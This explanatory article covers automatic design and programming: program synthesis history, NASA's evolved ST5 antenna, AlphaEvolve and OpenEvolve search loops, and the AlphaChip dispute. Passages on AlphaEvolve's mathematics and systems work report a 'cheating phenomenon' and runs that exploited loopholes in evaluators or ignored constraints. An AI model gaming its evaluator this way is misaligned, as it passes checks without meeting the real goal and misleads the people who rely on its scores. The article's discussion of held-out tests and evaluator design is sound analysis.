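# Automatic design and automatic programming, and who decides which ideas spread when AI helps create technology

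## What automatic design and automatic programming mean

In automatic design and automatic programming, people state what a design or program must do, and a machine produces it with little further human work. Engineers call this statement a specification. The designs include antennas, brackets and computer chips, and the programs range from a spreadsheet formula to a whole application.

The ambition to automate programming is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018), Solar-Lezama quotes Alan Turing's 1945 remark that in programming "any processes that are quite mechanical may be turned over to the machine itself". The meaning of "automatic programming" has changed several times since then, along with ideas of what is mechanical.

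### From paper tape to coding agents

In the 1940s, programmers punched their own programs into paper tape for the computer to read. Saul Gorn, then at the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground, wrote a paper called "Is Automatic Programming Feasible?" and argued that it was. His system would let a programmer write a short code such as CLA, and the computer would punch the matching holes. Programmers now call such a tool an assembler. David Parnas, a software engineer, tells this story in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), a set of essays on why he had concluded that nobody could write trustworthy software for the missile shield the United States was then planning.

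By the 1950s the phrase had come to mean compilers, programs that translate a language resembling algebra into the machine's own instructions. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, described the first two versions of FORTRAN, the IBM language whose development he led. The first FORTRAN paper, quoted by Gottschlich, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2018) in *The Three Pillars of Machine Programming*, aimed to have the IBM 704 computer do its own coding and "produce as good programs as human coders (but without the errors)". Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, thought FORTRAN was arguably a greater step than anything in the decades after it, because it let many more scientists use a computer without hiring a programmer. They also called automatic programming a moving target, since by 1992 nobody would have applied the term to a compiler.

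A compiler still needs an algorithm from its user. Program synthesis tries to do without one. Solar-Lezama defines it as a class of techniques that generate a program from requirements of two sorts, on what the code must do and on what kinds of code the machine may consider. What separates it from compiling, in his account, is search. A compiler applies fixed rules in a set order, whereas a synthesizer looks through many possible programs for one that meets the requirements. (He admits that the line is blurry, since some compilers search too.)

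The early program synthesizers were based on logic. The user stated the relation between input and output as a theorem, and an automatic theorem prover tried to prove it in a way that yielded a program. *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, an undated proposal from the Californian research institute SRI, called the results "unimpressive" compared with human work and partly blamed the unnatural language in which users had to state their theorems.

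Examples turned out to be an easier way to specify a program. FlashFill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, watches a user fill in a few cells, say "J. Smith" beside "John Smith", derives a small program from them and applies it to the rest of the column. Many programs would fit one or two examples. Gottschlich and colleagues explain that FlashFill works anyway because its makers restricted it to a small language for manipulating text and tuned how it ranks the programs in that language. They add that searching more widely is harder because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, and that in 2018 most synthesizers had trouble getting past a dozen or so lines.

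Large language models got past that limit in a different way. A large language model is a neural network, trained on text and code, that writes text and code in reply to a prompt. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, write code, run it and act on the results over many steps. These tools have brought the phrase "automatic programming" back into use. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, used it as the title of a post around the end of January 2026. He wanted a name for software that a person steers closely while a model writes the code. This would distinguish it from "vibe coding", Andrej Karpathy's 2025 term for describing a program loosely and accepting whatever comes out. Sanfilippo wrote that the same model gives vastly different results depending on who guides it. In July he was still insisting that automatic programming does not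 mean "I put the prompt, and the thing writes".

It is unclear how firm this distinction is in practice. The developer Simon Willison had already drawn much the same line in 2025, calling the responsible kind "agentic engineering". In May 2026 he reported that the two had started to blur in his own work, and that this upset him.

### Is a page of English a programming language?

Parnas wrote that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available". He argued that if a specification describes an algorithm, writing it is already programming, so little has changed. If it doesn't, the resulting program will usually be "woefully inefficient" and useless for a system with hard deadlines.

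The prediction about inefficiency now looks wrong. Solar-Lezama mentions AlphaCode, an early language-model system that wrote programs from the English problem statements of a programming competition and placed above the 50th percentile. Competition problems state a task and leave the contestant to choose the algorithm, and programs that run too slowly fail.

The claim that writing the specification is itself programming has lasted better. Gottschlich and colleagues concede that describing anything complex in the detail a machine needs "quickly becomes just programming by another name". Rich and Waters expected that people would still have to craft and debug whatever they typed into future automatic systems, and maintain it as their needs changed. Their evidence was that spreadsheets let office workers do without programmers but were as hard to keep in order as programs. Parnas had found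 that people make mistakes in specifications just as they do in algorithms, and improving the machine does not prevent those mistakes.

Unlike a FORTRAN program, though, an English description can leave open questions that a working program must answer, a difference the word "euphemism" obscures. Rich and Waters give the example of a function, described in two English sentences, that reads a string and returns the value of the octal number in it, or −1 if the string holds no such number. The sentences don't specify what type of number to return, whether the octal number may have a minus sign, or what happens if it is too big for the machine. Their Pascal version of the function settles all three. Designing a cash machine involves hundreds of such questions, including what to do when the line to the bank fails halfway through a withdrawal. Rich and Waters conclude that requirements are only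 ever approximations, and that an automatic system has to make a good-faith effort to fill them in.

This problem hardly arises with a compiler, because the language's designers have fixed most of what each statement means. A language model given a page of English has to choose among many programs that fit the page, and antirez points out that the vibe coder's result depends partly on the random sampling in that run. So Parnas's remark still describes the programmer who dictates every decision that matters. It fits much less well when somebody writes the page and accepts the result, because then the model has made the remaining decisions, including some about design.

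### Automatic design and the search loop

In computer-aided drafting, the engineer chooses the shape. She draws a part on the screen, and the software stores it, measures it and perhaps simulates how far it will bend. If it bends too far, she changes the drawing and tries again. In automatic design, she specifies what the part must achieve and how to score an attempt, and the software proposes the shapes. A program at IBM did something similar in 1963, when it searched for logic circuits that could recognise printed characters and tested them on samples of print. A recent example comes from NASA's EXCITE telescope. An engineer named McClelland told the trade magazine Digital Engineering 24/7 that a human designer had met one need with a bracket, while the software produced a much stiffer criss-cross pattern.

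Most methods of automatic design, and many of automatic programming, share one procedure. It has two working parts. A candidate is one design or program that the machine has proposed and nobody has yet accepted. An evaluator is the automatic test or score that compares candidates; some papers call it a fitness function, others a reward. The search loop is the repeated cycle of proposing candidates, scoring them, keeping some and building new ones from those:

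1. People write the specification, the evaluator and an encoding, which is a way of writing down any candidate as data.
2. The program makes a first batch of candidates, at random or from existing designs.
3. The evaluator scores every candidate in the batch.
4. The program keeps some candidates, mostly those with the better scores, and discards the rest.
5. The program builds new candidates from the survivors, by altering one slightly or by combining two.
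6. The program returns to step 3. It stops when a candidate is good enough, when the scores no longer improve or when the computing budget runs out.
7. People test the best candidate by other means and decide whether to use it.

*Generative Representations for Computer-Automated Evolutionary Design* points out that the encoding in step 1 matters because the system cannot produce a design that the encoding cannot express. For example, if an encoding lists only the length and width of a table leg, the system can find better table legs but cannot design a chair.

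Step 3 may run millions of times, so the evaluator has to use little time and computing power. Its score is therefore often a proxy measure, an easily computed stand-in for what people want. The loop may then find candidates that score well without delivering what people meant the score to measure. Researchers call this gaming the evaluator. One safeguard is a held-out test, which the loop does not use while improving the candidates, so they cannot adapt to it.

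### An antenna for three small satellites

One early product of the loop, an antenna, went into orbit on NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission. The mission consisted of three satellites, each about half a metre across and 25 kilograms in weight, meant to measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Each satellite needed two small antennas to communicate with a dish on the ground. The mission team hired the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University to design them by conventional means, while a group at NASA's Ames Research Center worked on the same problem with an evolutionary algorithm, a search loop that imitates breeding and mutation. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) gives the details.

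The specification came from the mission. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm wide. It had to transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at about 7,209 MHz, with little of the signal reflected back down the cable at either frequency. Engineers measure this reflection by the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), where 1 means no reflection. The limits were 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving. The antenna's gain, the strength of the signal in a given direction, had to reach 0 dBic everywhere between 40° and 80° from the vertical axis. Zero dBic is the level of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions.

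From experience with wire antennas the engineers settled the general form in advance: four identical bent arms around a central axis. Evolution had only to find one arm. They encoded it as a little program in the style of LOGO, the children's language in which a "turtle" draws lines as it moves. The command forward(length, radius) adds a piece of wire, and three rotate commands turn the heading about the x, y or z axis. Thus

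rotate-z(0.5236) forward(1.0, 0.032)

turns the heading by 30° and adds a wire 1 cm long and 0.032 cm in radius. The commands sat in a tree, and where the tree forked, so did the wire. The software then copied the finished arm three times, at quarter turns, to make the whole antenna.

The published fitness function multiplies three numbers, and lower is better:

F = vswr × gain × outlier

- vswr is the product of a receiving term and a transmitting term. With v for the measured ratio, the receiving term is v + 2(v − 1.25) when v is above 1.25, simply v between 1.1 and 1.25, and 1.1 for anything lower. The transmitting term is the same with 1.15 in place of 1.25.
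- gain is 1 plus a tenth of the total shortfall below 0.5 dBic, added up over directions 5° apart, from 40° to 90° off the axis and all the way round.
- outlier is 1 plus 0.1 for every one of those directions in which the gain is below 0.01 dBic.

Suppose an antenna exactly meets the mission's reflection limits, 1.5 for receiving and 1.2 for transmitting, and does well in every direction except one, where it dips to −0.5 dBic. The receiving term is 2.0 and the transmitting term 1.3, which makes vswr 2.6. The one bad direction makes gain and outlier 1.1 each, so F is about 3.15. Without the dip, the antenna would meet the mission's limits but still score 2.6, more than twice the lowest possible F of 1.21. The engineers had deliberately made the evaluator stricter than the specification. For instance, they included half a decibel of headroom to allow for errors in the simulator.

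That simulator was a standard electromagnetics program. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths wide, too big to model in full for every candidate, so the engineers simulated each antenna on an infinite metal plate. They then simulated the best designs again on a plate the size and shape of the satellite's top. To avoid designs that would work only if a technician bent each wire perfectly, the engineers had the program score every candidate several times, with small random errors in the angles and wire radii, and count only the worst score. The program evolved a population of 200 candidates this way. A second algorithm, run separately, used unbranched arms, each stored as a list of coordinates, and its fitness function measured only gain.

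The winner of the branching runs, ST5-3-10, looked like a bent paper clip with twigs. Its encoding was also untidy, with up to a dozen rotation commands in a row where two would have done. Lohn and colleagues built the antenna and measured it in an echo-free chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. These measurements served as a held-out test. They declared the antenna fully compliant, although its measured VSWR was slightly over the limits. They attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and expected proper matching to fix it.

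Accounts differ on whether the evolved antennas were better than the contractor's human-designed one, a quadrifilar helix (four wires wound in a spiral). According to the 2003 paper, the helix did not strictly meet the required gain pattern, but the mission's managers were content with it because it came closer to a second, "desired" pattern that favoured directions near the horizon. A year later, Lohn, Hornby and Linden entered the evolved antennas in a competition for machine results that rival human ones. They described them as "comparable in performance" to the helix, but also wrote that the helix had failed the requirements. *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2011), the journal version by Hornby, Lohn and Linden, reports that both evolved antennas outperformed the helix. All these comparisons come from the team that evolved the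 antennas, and the requirement the helix missed was one its customer had agreed to relax.

The measurements are stronger evidence. In a 2006 conference paper, Linden, Hornby and colleagues reported testing pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the satellite. Two helical antennas reached an efficiency of 38%, one helical and one evolved antenna reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%. The evolved design also needed no phasing circuit, and the team estimated that it took three person-months of work, compared with about five for the helical design.

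ST5-3-10 never flew. During its flight tests, the mission changed launch vehicles, and the satellites were now bound for a much lower orbit. There they would also need some signal straight up, with a gain of at least −5 dBic between 0° and 40° from the axis. The old encoding produced antennas with four symmetrical arms, whose signals cancel out in that direction, so evolving more designs with it would not have helped. The engineers changed the encoding to a single arm, and ruled out branches because they had found branched wires hard to build accurately. They also rewrote the evaluator to give each angle its own target and weight. Since the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, they replaced the count of bad directions with a term for how smooth the signal was all the way round.

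Less than a month after the change, the team had a new antenna, ST5-33-142-7. NASA launched the satellites with it on board on 22 March 2006, and the team says it was the first computer-evolved hardware in space. The speed is probably the project's most telling result. Once the loop existed, meeting a new specification took a few weeks, though people who understood antennas had to spend those weeks working out why the old form could not work.

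### Five questions to ask of any case

Researchers who study cultural evolution treat ideas and techniques as populations that change over time. They divide the process into variation, which produces new ideas, selection, which keeps some ideas over others, and transmission, which copies ideas from one user or generation to the next. A search loop automates variation and selection, and it automates a little transmission whenever it builds new candidates from old ones. Copying in the wider world mostly happens after the loop has stopped.

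"The computer designed it" blurs these parts together, and five questions separate them again. The antenna supplies a first set of answers.

1. Who stated the problem? The mission's managers did, and they restated it when the orbit changed.
2. Who wrote the evaluator? The engineers at Ames and their partners, who chose the weights, the headroom and the simulator. They also chose the encoding, and with it the range of antennas that could turn up at all.
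3. What produced the candidates? Random changes and recombination, inside the form that the engineers had picked.
4. Who kept or dropped them? The fitness function dropped nearly all of them, unseen by anyone. People chose which of the finalists to build. According to Tech Briefs, the team built and tested two new antennas after the change of orbit, and the mission approved one.
5. How did the result spread? The antenna itself fitted one mission and went no further than its satellites. The method travelled: by 2006 the same group had used it on an antenna for NASA's TDRS-C communications satellite, with a new basic form, again of the engineers' choosing.

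## AlphaEvolve, a language model that improves programs against an automatic test

The algorithm that produced the ST5 antenna changed its candidate designs at random and used their scores to choose which to keep. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, runs the same kind of search loop on computer programs, but a large language model makes the changes. Because the model was trained on a lot of code, its changes tend to resemble those a programmer might try.

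Its forerunner was FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at the same laboratory published in 2023. FunSearch rewrote a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of replies from a small language model. It still found new solutions to an open problem in combinatorics and better rules for packing items into bins. According to the white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the newer system can change whole files of several hundred lines, in any programming language, and needs only thousands of replies. Its evaluator can run for hours on many machines, whereas FunSearch's had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor.

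### One turn of the loop

The user starts with a program that works, however badly. Special comments mark the beginning and end of each part that AlphaEvolve may change. The rest stays fixed and connects those parts to the evaluator, a function that runs the program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a program that trains a neural network to recognise images.

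1. The software picks a "parent" program from its database, along with some earlier programs as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. In the example the parent labels 86.2% of the images correctly and the earlier program 79.6%. Users can add equations, advice or whole research papers. A language model can also suggest instructions for the prompt, which the software evolves in a database of their own.
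2. The language model replies with edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the parent and gives the text that should replace it. Here the model increases the network's building blocks from three to six and adds weight decay, a standard way of keeping a network from fitting its training data too closely.
3. The software applies the edits and scores the new program in stages. It begins with small, easy tests, and only programs that do well enough go on to harder ones. This matters because a full evaluation can use around 100 hours of computer time.
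4. The new program goes into the database with its scores, and the loop starts again.

The 2025 version got most of its suggestions from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast, and occasional better ones from the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro.

If the database kept only the highest scorers, it would soon fill up with near copies of one program. Novikov and colleagues say only that AlphaEvolve's database is "inspired by" a combination of two methods from evolutionary computing that help prevent this. In an island model, several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange members, so one early success cannot take over all of them. MAP-Elites sorts programs into boxes by some feature and keeps the best program in each box. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, gives program length and code complexity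 as examples of such features. A long program with a middling score can therefore survive if it beats the other long programs, and a later prompt may include it, allowing the language model to reuse one of its techniques in a short program.

The AlphaEvolve paper also tests how much each part of the system contributes, using matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. Results were clearly worse when the model was given the original program every time instead of the improved ones. Leaving the background information out of the prompt also made results worse.

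### From 49 multiplications to 48

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it in seven. He multiplied sums of entries, such as (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), then added and subtracted the seven products to get the answer.

AlphaEvolve found a method that multiplies two 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications of numbers and works when the entries are complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. Strassen's method treats each matrix as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks and multiplies the two grids with seven block multiplications. Each of those takes seven multiplications of numbers, so the total is 49.

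Saving one multiplication sounds trivial, but the method applies to larger matrices too. Split an n×n matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, each n/4 wide. Multiplying two such matrices takes 48 block multiplications, each of which splits again in the same way. If M(n) is the number of multiplications, then

M(n) = 48 × M(n/4), so M(n) = n^(log₄ 48) when n is a power of 4.

The new method's exponent, log₄ 48, is about 2.792, compared with about 2.807 for Strassen's (log₂ 7, which equals log₄ 49) and 3 for the ordinary method. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes five levels of splitting, so the new method uses 48⁵ multiplications, about 255 million, compared with 49⁵, about 282 million, for Strassen's. This saves nearly 10%, not counting the additions. Theorists have long known of methods with much lower exponents, but these are faster only for impractically large matrices.

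AlphaEvolve found the 48 products indirectly, by improving a program that searches for them. Mathematicians describe the multiplication of two 4×4 matrices as a three-dimensional table of numbers, with 16 entries along each side. Any way of writing that table as a sum of 48 simple pieces gives a method with 48 multiplications. The starting program was a standard numerical optimiser, which adjusts the pieces until they add up to the table. The evaluator ran each candidate program from different random starts and recorded the smallest number of pieces it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded every value to a whole or half number, so that a solution had to be exact. The published example took 15 changes, including the addition of random noise and a penalty that pulled values towards whole and half numbers.

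This evaluator is hard to improve on because anyone can multiply out the 48 products and check the algebra, which would expose a wrong method. In all, AlphaEvolve beat the lowest known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. For 3×3 matrices, it only matched the 23 multiplications known since 1976.

### How new was the result?

Novikov and colleagues called it the first improvement on Strassen "in this setting" after 56 years. The qualification is necessary because AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had already found a method with 47 multiplications in 2022, though it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. They also acknowledge in a footnote to the white paper that other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed. Those methods don't work recursively on larger matrices, so they don't lower the exponent. They typically rely on x × y equaling y × x, which is true of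 numbers but not of matrix blocks.

Within weeks, people improved on AlphaEvolve's version by showing that the complex numbers were unnecessary. In June, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, 2025) gave a method that uses only fractions and works in any number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) followed in March. The claim still holds in its narrow form.

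### What Google did with it

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. The figures come from Google, and outsiders can't easily check them because they depend on its private workloads and machines.

One use is in Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory while it still has processors free is partly wasted. AlphaEvolve evolved a short rule for ranking the machines that could take a job. If c is the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory, then

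score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the machine with the highest score ranks first. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 10 cores and 40 GB free, so c and m are both 0.2 and the score is −2.4. Machine B has 4 cores and 80 GB free, so c is 0.5, m is 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The rule prefers A. On B the job would leave 2 cores beside 72 GB of memory, much of which might then go unused.

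The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Engineers then tested the rule on recent held-out data and installed it across the company. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. They preferred it to a neural network trained for the same job partly because engineers could read and debug it.

The circuit change was more modest. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's chip for machine learning, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Novikov and colleagues report that the software used later in the design process had independently found the same saving. The finished chip might therefore have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

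A third use was to speed up the training of Gemini, the language model that also writes AlphaEvolve's proposals. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices too big for the chip's fast memory, so a small program called a kernel cuts them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the hardware. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the size, using half of the matrix shapes collected from users, and engineers tested the rule on the other half. The company reports that the kernel ran 23% faster on average, that Gemini's total training time fell by 1%, and that optimizing the kernel took days instead of months.

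This creates a feedback loop in which a proposal from one version of Gemini shortens the training of the next version, which can then write proposals itself. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better with a stronger model, so the loop could in principle build on itself. But a 1% saving shortens a 100-day training run by only one day, and Google still has to use the saved computing time to build a better model. Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and said one round of the loop takes "on the order of months". They suggested training future models on what AlphaEvolve had achieved, which would affect the quality of the proposals more directly. AlphaEvolve's basic search procedure remains the one its engineers wrote, unlike that of self-modifying agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

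### Sixty-seven problems in mathematics

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports AlphaEvolve's successes and failures on 67 problems. The team included the mathematician Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, who had also worked on the white paper. In most cases AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer, and in several it found a better one. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. On one easy problem, beating the published record cost a few dollars in model fees.

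They mostly used what they call search mode, in which each candidate is a program that gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it can. A call to a language model is slow and expensive, but one call can produce a program that then tries millions of objects cheaply.

In generalizer mode, the program has to solve a problem for every size at once. One example was the Kakeya problem in a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is prime and the arithmetic wraps around at p. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction with ¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛ points, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, that is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. The improvement is small, since the best earlier formula had the same first two terms.

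The evaluator had tested the construction on many primes, which does not prove that it works for all of them. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

AlphaEvolve struggled when the score didn't show which changes brought it closer to a solution. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. A score that counted the touching cylinders would have given no credit for a near miss, and the search went faster with a score based on the distances between them. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody has had time to try. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems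 that need a really new idea.

They also encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the evaluator. A typical flaw was checking a condition only at certain points when it should hold everywhere. If the evaluator tests whether a function is positive at a thousand points, a function that dips below zero only between those points will pass.

Human advice made a large difference. On a problem related to Kakeya sets in a plane of q² points, AlphaEvolve's first constructions left out only about q log q points. The mathematicians then told it, without explaining how, that it could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large. It immediately found constructions that left out about that many. They also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the person using it was an expert in the problem.

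The few hours of preparation may understate the work involved. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues were unusually experienced users, and they acknowledge that their prompts improved with practice.

### Computer systems, at under $20 a task

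In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that research on computer systems suits this method especially well. For example, researchers can test a new way of scheduling jobs by running it on recorded workloads and measuring how long the jobs take. The group, at the University of California, Berkeley, tried 11 tasks with OpenEvolve, a free program based on AlphaEvolve's published ideas. No run cost more than $20 or lasted more than 12 hours, although people usually spent between a few hours and a few days preparing each one.

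Their most striking result concerns language models that consist of many "experts", only some of which work on any given word. The operator has to spread the busy experts evenly over the processors. A free program from the Chinese company DeepSeek took 540 milliseconds to rearrange them, and an unpublished one from a leading AI laboratory took 19.6. OpenEvolve started from the free program and cut the time to 3.7 milliseconds by dealing the experts out in a zigzag, as children do when they pick teams fairly. The unpublished program used the same trick, which OpenEvolve's language models are unlikely to have seen in training. Cheng and colleagues call the result a fivefold speed-up over the unpublished program, but their summary table lists only a twofold one for the task.

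Another task was to save money by renting cloud computers that are cheap because the provider can take them back at any moment. The evolved policy saved 7% more on average than the best published one. During the search, the evaluator used 30% of the recorded workloads. The final figure covers the full set, apparently including that 30%, so the policy was not tested entirely on new workloads.

Some tasks went less well. A method for compressing a language model reached about the same size as the existing method, but the compressed model was 14.2% worse at predicting text. For scheduling database transactions as they arrive, OpenEvolve only rediscovered the best published algorithm. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the paper describing it was in the language model's training data. When they relaxed the rules so that the program could plan a whole batch in advance, OpenEvolve found an algorithm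 they had not seen published.

They also had a language model sort the failures in 420 runs. Some programs crashed, and some searches settled early on a mediocre idea or kept repeating the same ideas. Others ignored a constraint, fitted the test data too closely or exploited a loophole in the evaluator. Loopholes are a particular danger here because most of the evaluators were simulators, and Cheng and colleagues describe building a simulator that is both faithful and inexpensive to run as "far from trivial".

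They expect researchers to spend more time choosing and formulating problems. In their survey of 31 doctoral students, designing and evaluating algorithms took up about 40% of the work on a project. OpenEvolve automates much of that part. The students would still have to choose the problem, build the evaluator and write the paper.

### AlphaEvolve in 2026

Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a service. It announced a private trial in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and opened the service to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). Google supplies the language models, the database and the software that builds the prompts. The customer is responsible for the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve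 agent*.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, describes the system as a regular tool in the design of new TPUs. It also says the system cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. Among customers, it reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its models, and that FM Logistic used it to improve its routes by 10.4%. These are promotional claims without the details needed to check them. ArchAgent, a system for designing parts of processors, also runs on AlphaEvolve.

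The mathematical results are easier to check. Znews' *Google gây sốc*, a Vietnamese news report, lists five improved bounds on Ramsey numbers. For example, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on R(3,13) from 60 to 61. R(3,13) is the smallest number of guests at which a party must include either three people who all know each other or 13 who are all strangers to each other. An example of a 60-guest party with neither group proves the new bound, and a computer can check it.

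### Problems without an evaluator

AlphaEvolve works only on problems for which someone can write an evaluator, which Novikov and colleagues call its main limitation. It cannot test thousands of new materials, for example, if each must be made by hand in a laboratory. A simulator can help, but the candidates then adapt to the simulator, including its mistakes. AlphaEvolve can also ask a language model to grade qualities such as a program's simplicity, but its developers have not optimised it for problems where such grading is the main test.

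Formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program or result is correct, can provide a stricter test where the requirements are precise enough. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) combined it with teams of agents to improve algorithms for quantum computers. People still have to decide what the proof should establish.

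### Who decided what

People stated every problem. Gómez-Serrano and Tao suggested most of the open mathematical problems in the white paper and advised on how to present them to AlphaEvolve, while Google chose which parts of its own infrastructure to improve. People also wrote the evaluators, which defined what counted as a better program. They decided which past workloads to replay for Borg, and replaced a count with distances for the cylinders.

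Gemini produced the candidates by drawing on its training data, the earlier programs in the prompt and any advice the user gave, a more varied mix of sources than the random changes behind the antenna. It could change only the marked parts of the program. The evaluator and the database then kept or dropped the candidates, most of which no one looked at. People made the final choice about what went into use. TPU designers checked the circuit, and Google's engineers decided to install the scheduling rule.

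The scheduling rule reached all of Google's data centres because Google decided to install it. Novikov and colleagues put the matrix methods in a public notebook, where any mathematician could use them. Google kept the program closed, but the search method spread through the white paper, and others soon wrote free versions such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which introduces another free version, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems.

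## Chips, from AlphaChip to processors designed from a page of text

AlphaEvolve made a small edit to a TPU circuit that engineers had already designed. To design a whole chip, engineers first write a specification of what it must do, how fast it must run and how much area and power it may use. They then use a language such as Verilog to describe circuits that meet the specification, and simulate this description to find mistakes. Next, software turns the description into logic gates. Finally, engineers use more software to decide where each part sits and how the wires run, producing the layout a factory works from.

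Automatic design has long had a role in the last of these steps. Since 2021 it has spread back towards the specification.

### AlphaChip and its reward

A modern chip contains many small gates and some much larger ready-made blocks, mostly memories, called macros. If two macros that exchange a lot of data are far apart, the long wires between them slow the chip down and use more power. No known method can find the best arrangement for a large chip in a reasonable time, so engineers place macros partly by hand and partly with approximate methods.

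In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a method for designing chip layouts, now known as AlphaChip, in *Nature*. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. They claimed that AlphaChip produced layouts in under six hours that were at least as good as those of human engineers on every important measure, including power, speed and area.

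AlphaChip divides the surface of the chip into a grid and groups the small gates into clusters. The network puts down the macros one by one, each in the middle of a grid square. A simpler program then arranges the clusters, and only after that does the network get its reward, which is the negative of this cost:

cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

The weights can vary, but outside researchers later used these. All three terms are quick estimates. Density rises where parts crowd together, and congestion rises where too many wires would have to pass through the same gap. The weighted sum is a proxy for the chip's real speed and power, which engineers learn only after other software has routed every wire.

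The network can train on other chips first, which is called pre-training. For the main results in *Nature*, Google pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 blocks. On Ariane, an open-source processor, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to get close to the result a pre-trained one reached in six.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

One older method, simulated annealing, makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros, and keeps those that improve it. Early on it also keeps some that make the layout worse, so it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre one. The *Nature* paper reported that AlphaChip beat simulated annealing. In 2022 a second team at Google, which included the chip-design researcher Igor Markov, claimed that a properly tuned version of annealing beat AlphaChip.

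Google did not publish that study. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean write in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), their reply to the critics, that an internal committee found the experiments did not support the study's conclusions. Markov later worked for Synopsys, which sells competing design software. In November 2024 he published a critique in *Communications of the ACM* based on the unpublished study and one other. He alleged that the work could not be reproduced, that results were cherry-picked and misreported, and that test data had probably leaked into training. Goldie and colleagues reply that he gave no evidence of misconduct and did not disclose that he had co-written one of the two studies.

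*Nature* had already looked into the complaints. It attached an editor's note to the paper in September 2023 and started a second round of peer review. In April 2024 an editor concluded that there was "little that actually needs correcting", according to a letter that Goldie and colleagues quote. That September the journal removed the note and published an addendum with more detail about the method. The paper stood, but only experiments can settle whether AlphaChip places macros better than older methods do.

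The most thorough outside experiments are in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), who had heavily revised it by November 2025. (This is not the Cheng who led the OpenEvolve tests at Berkeley.) Kahng also has a stake, since he was senior author of RePlAce, one of the methods that AlphaChip's developers claimed to beat.

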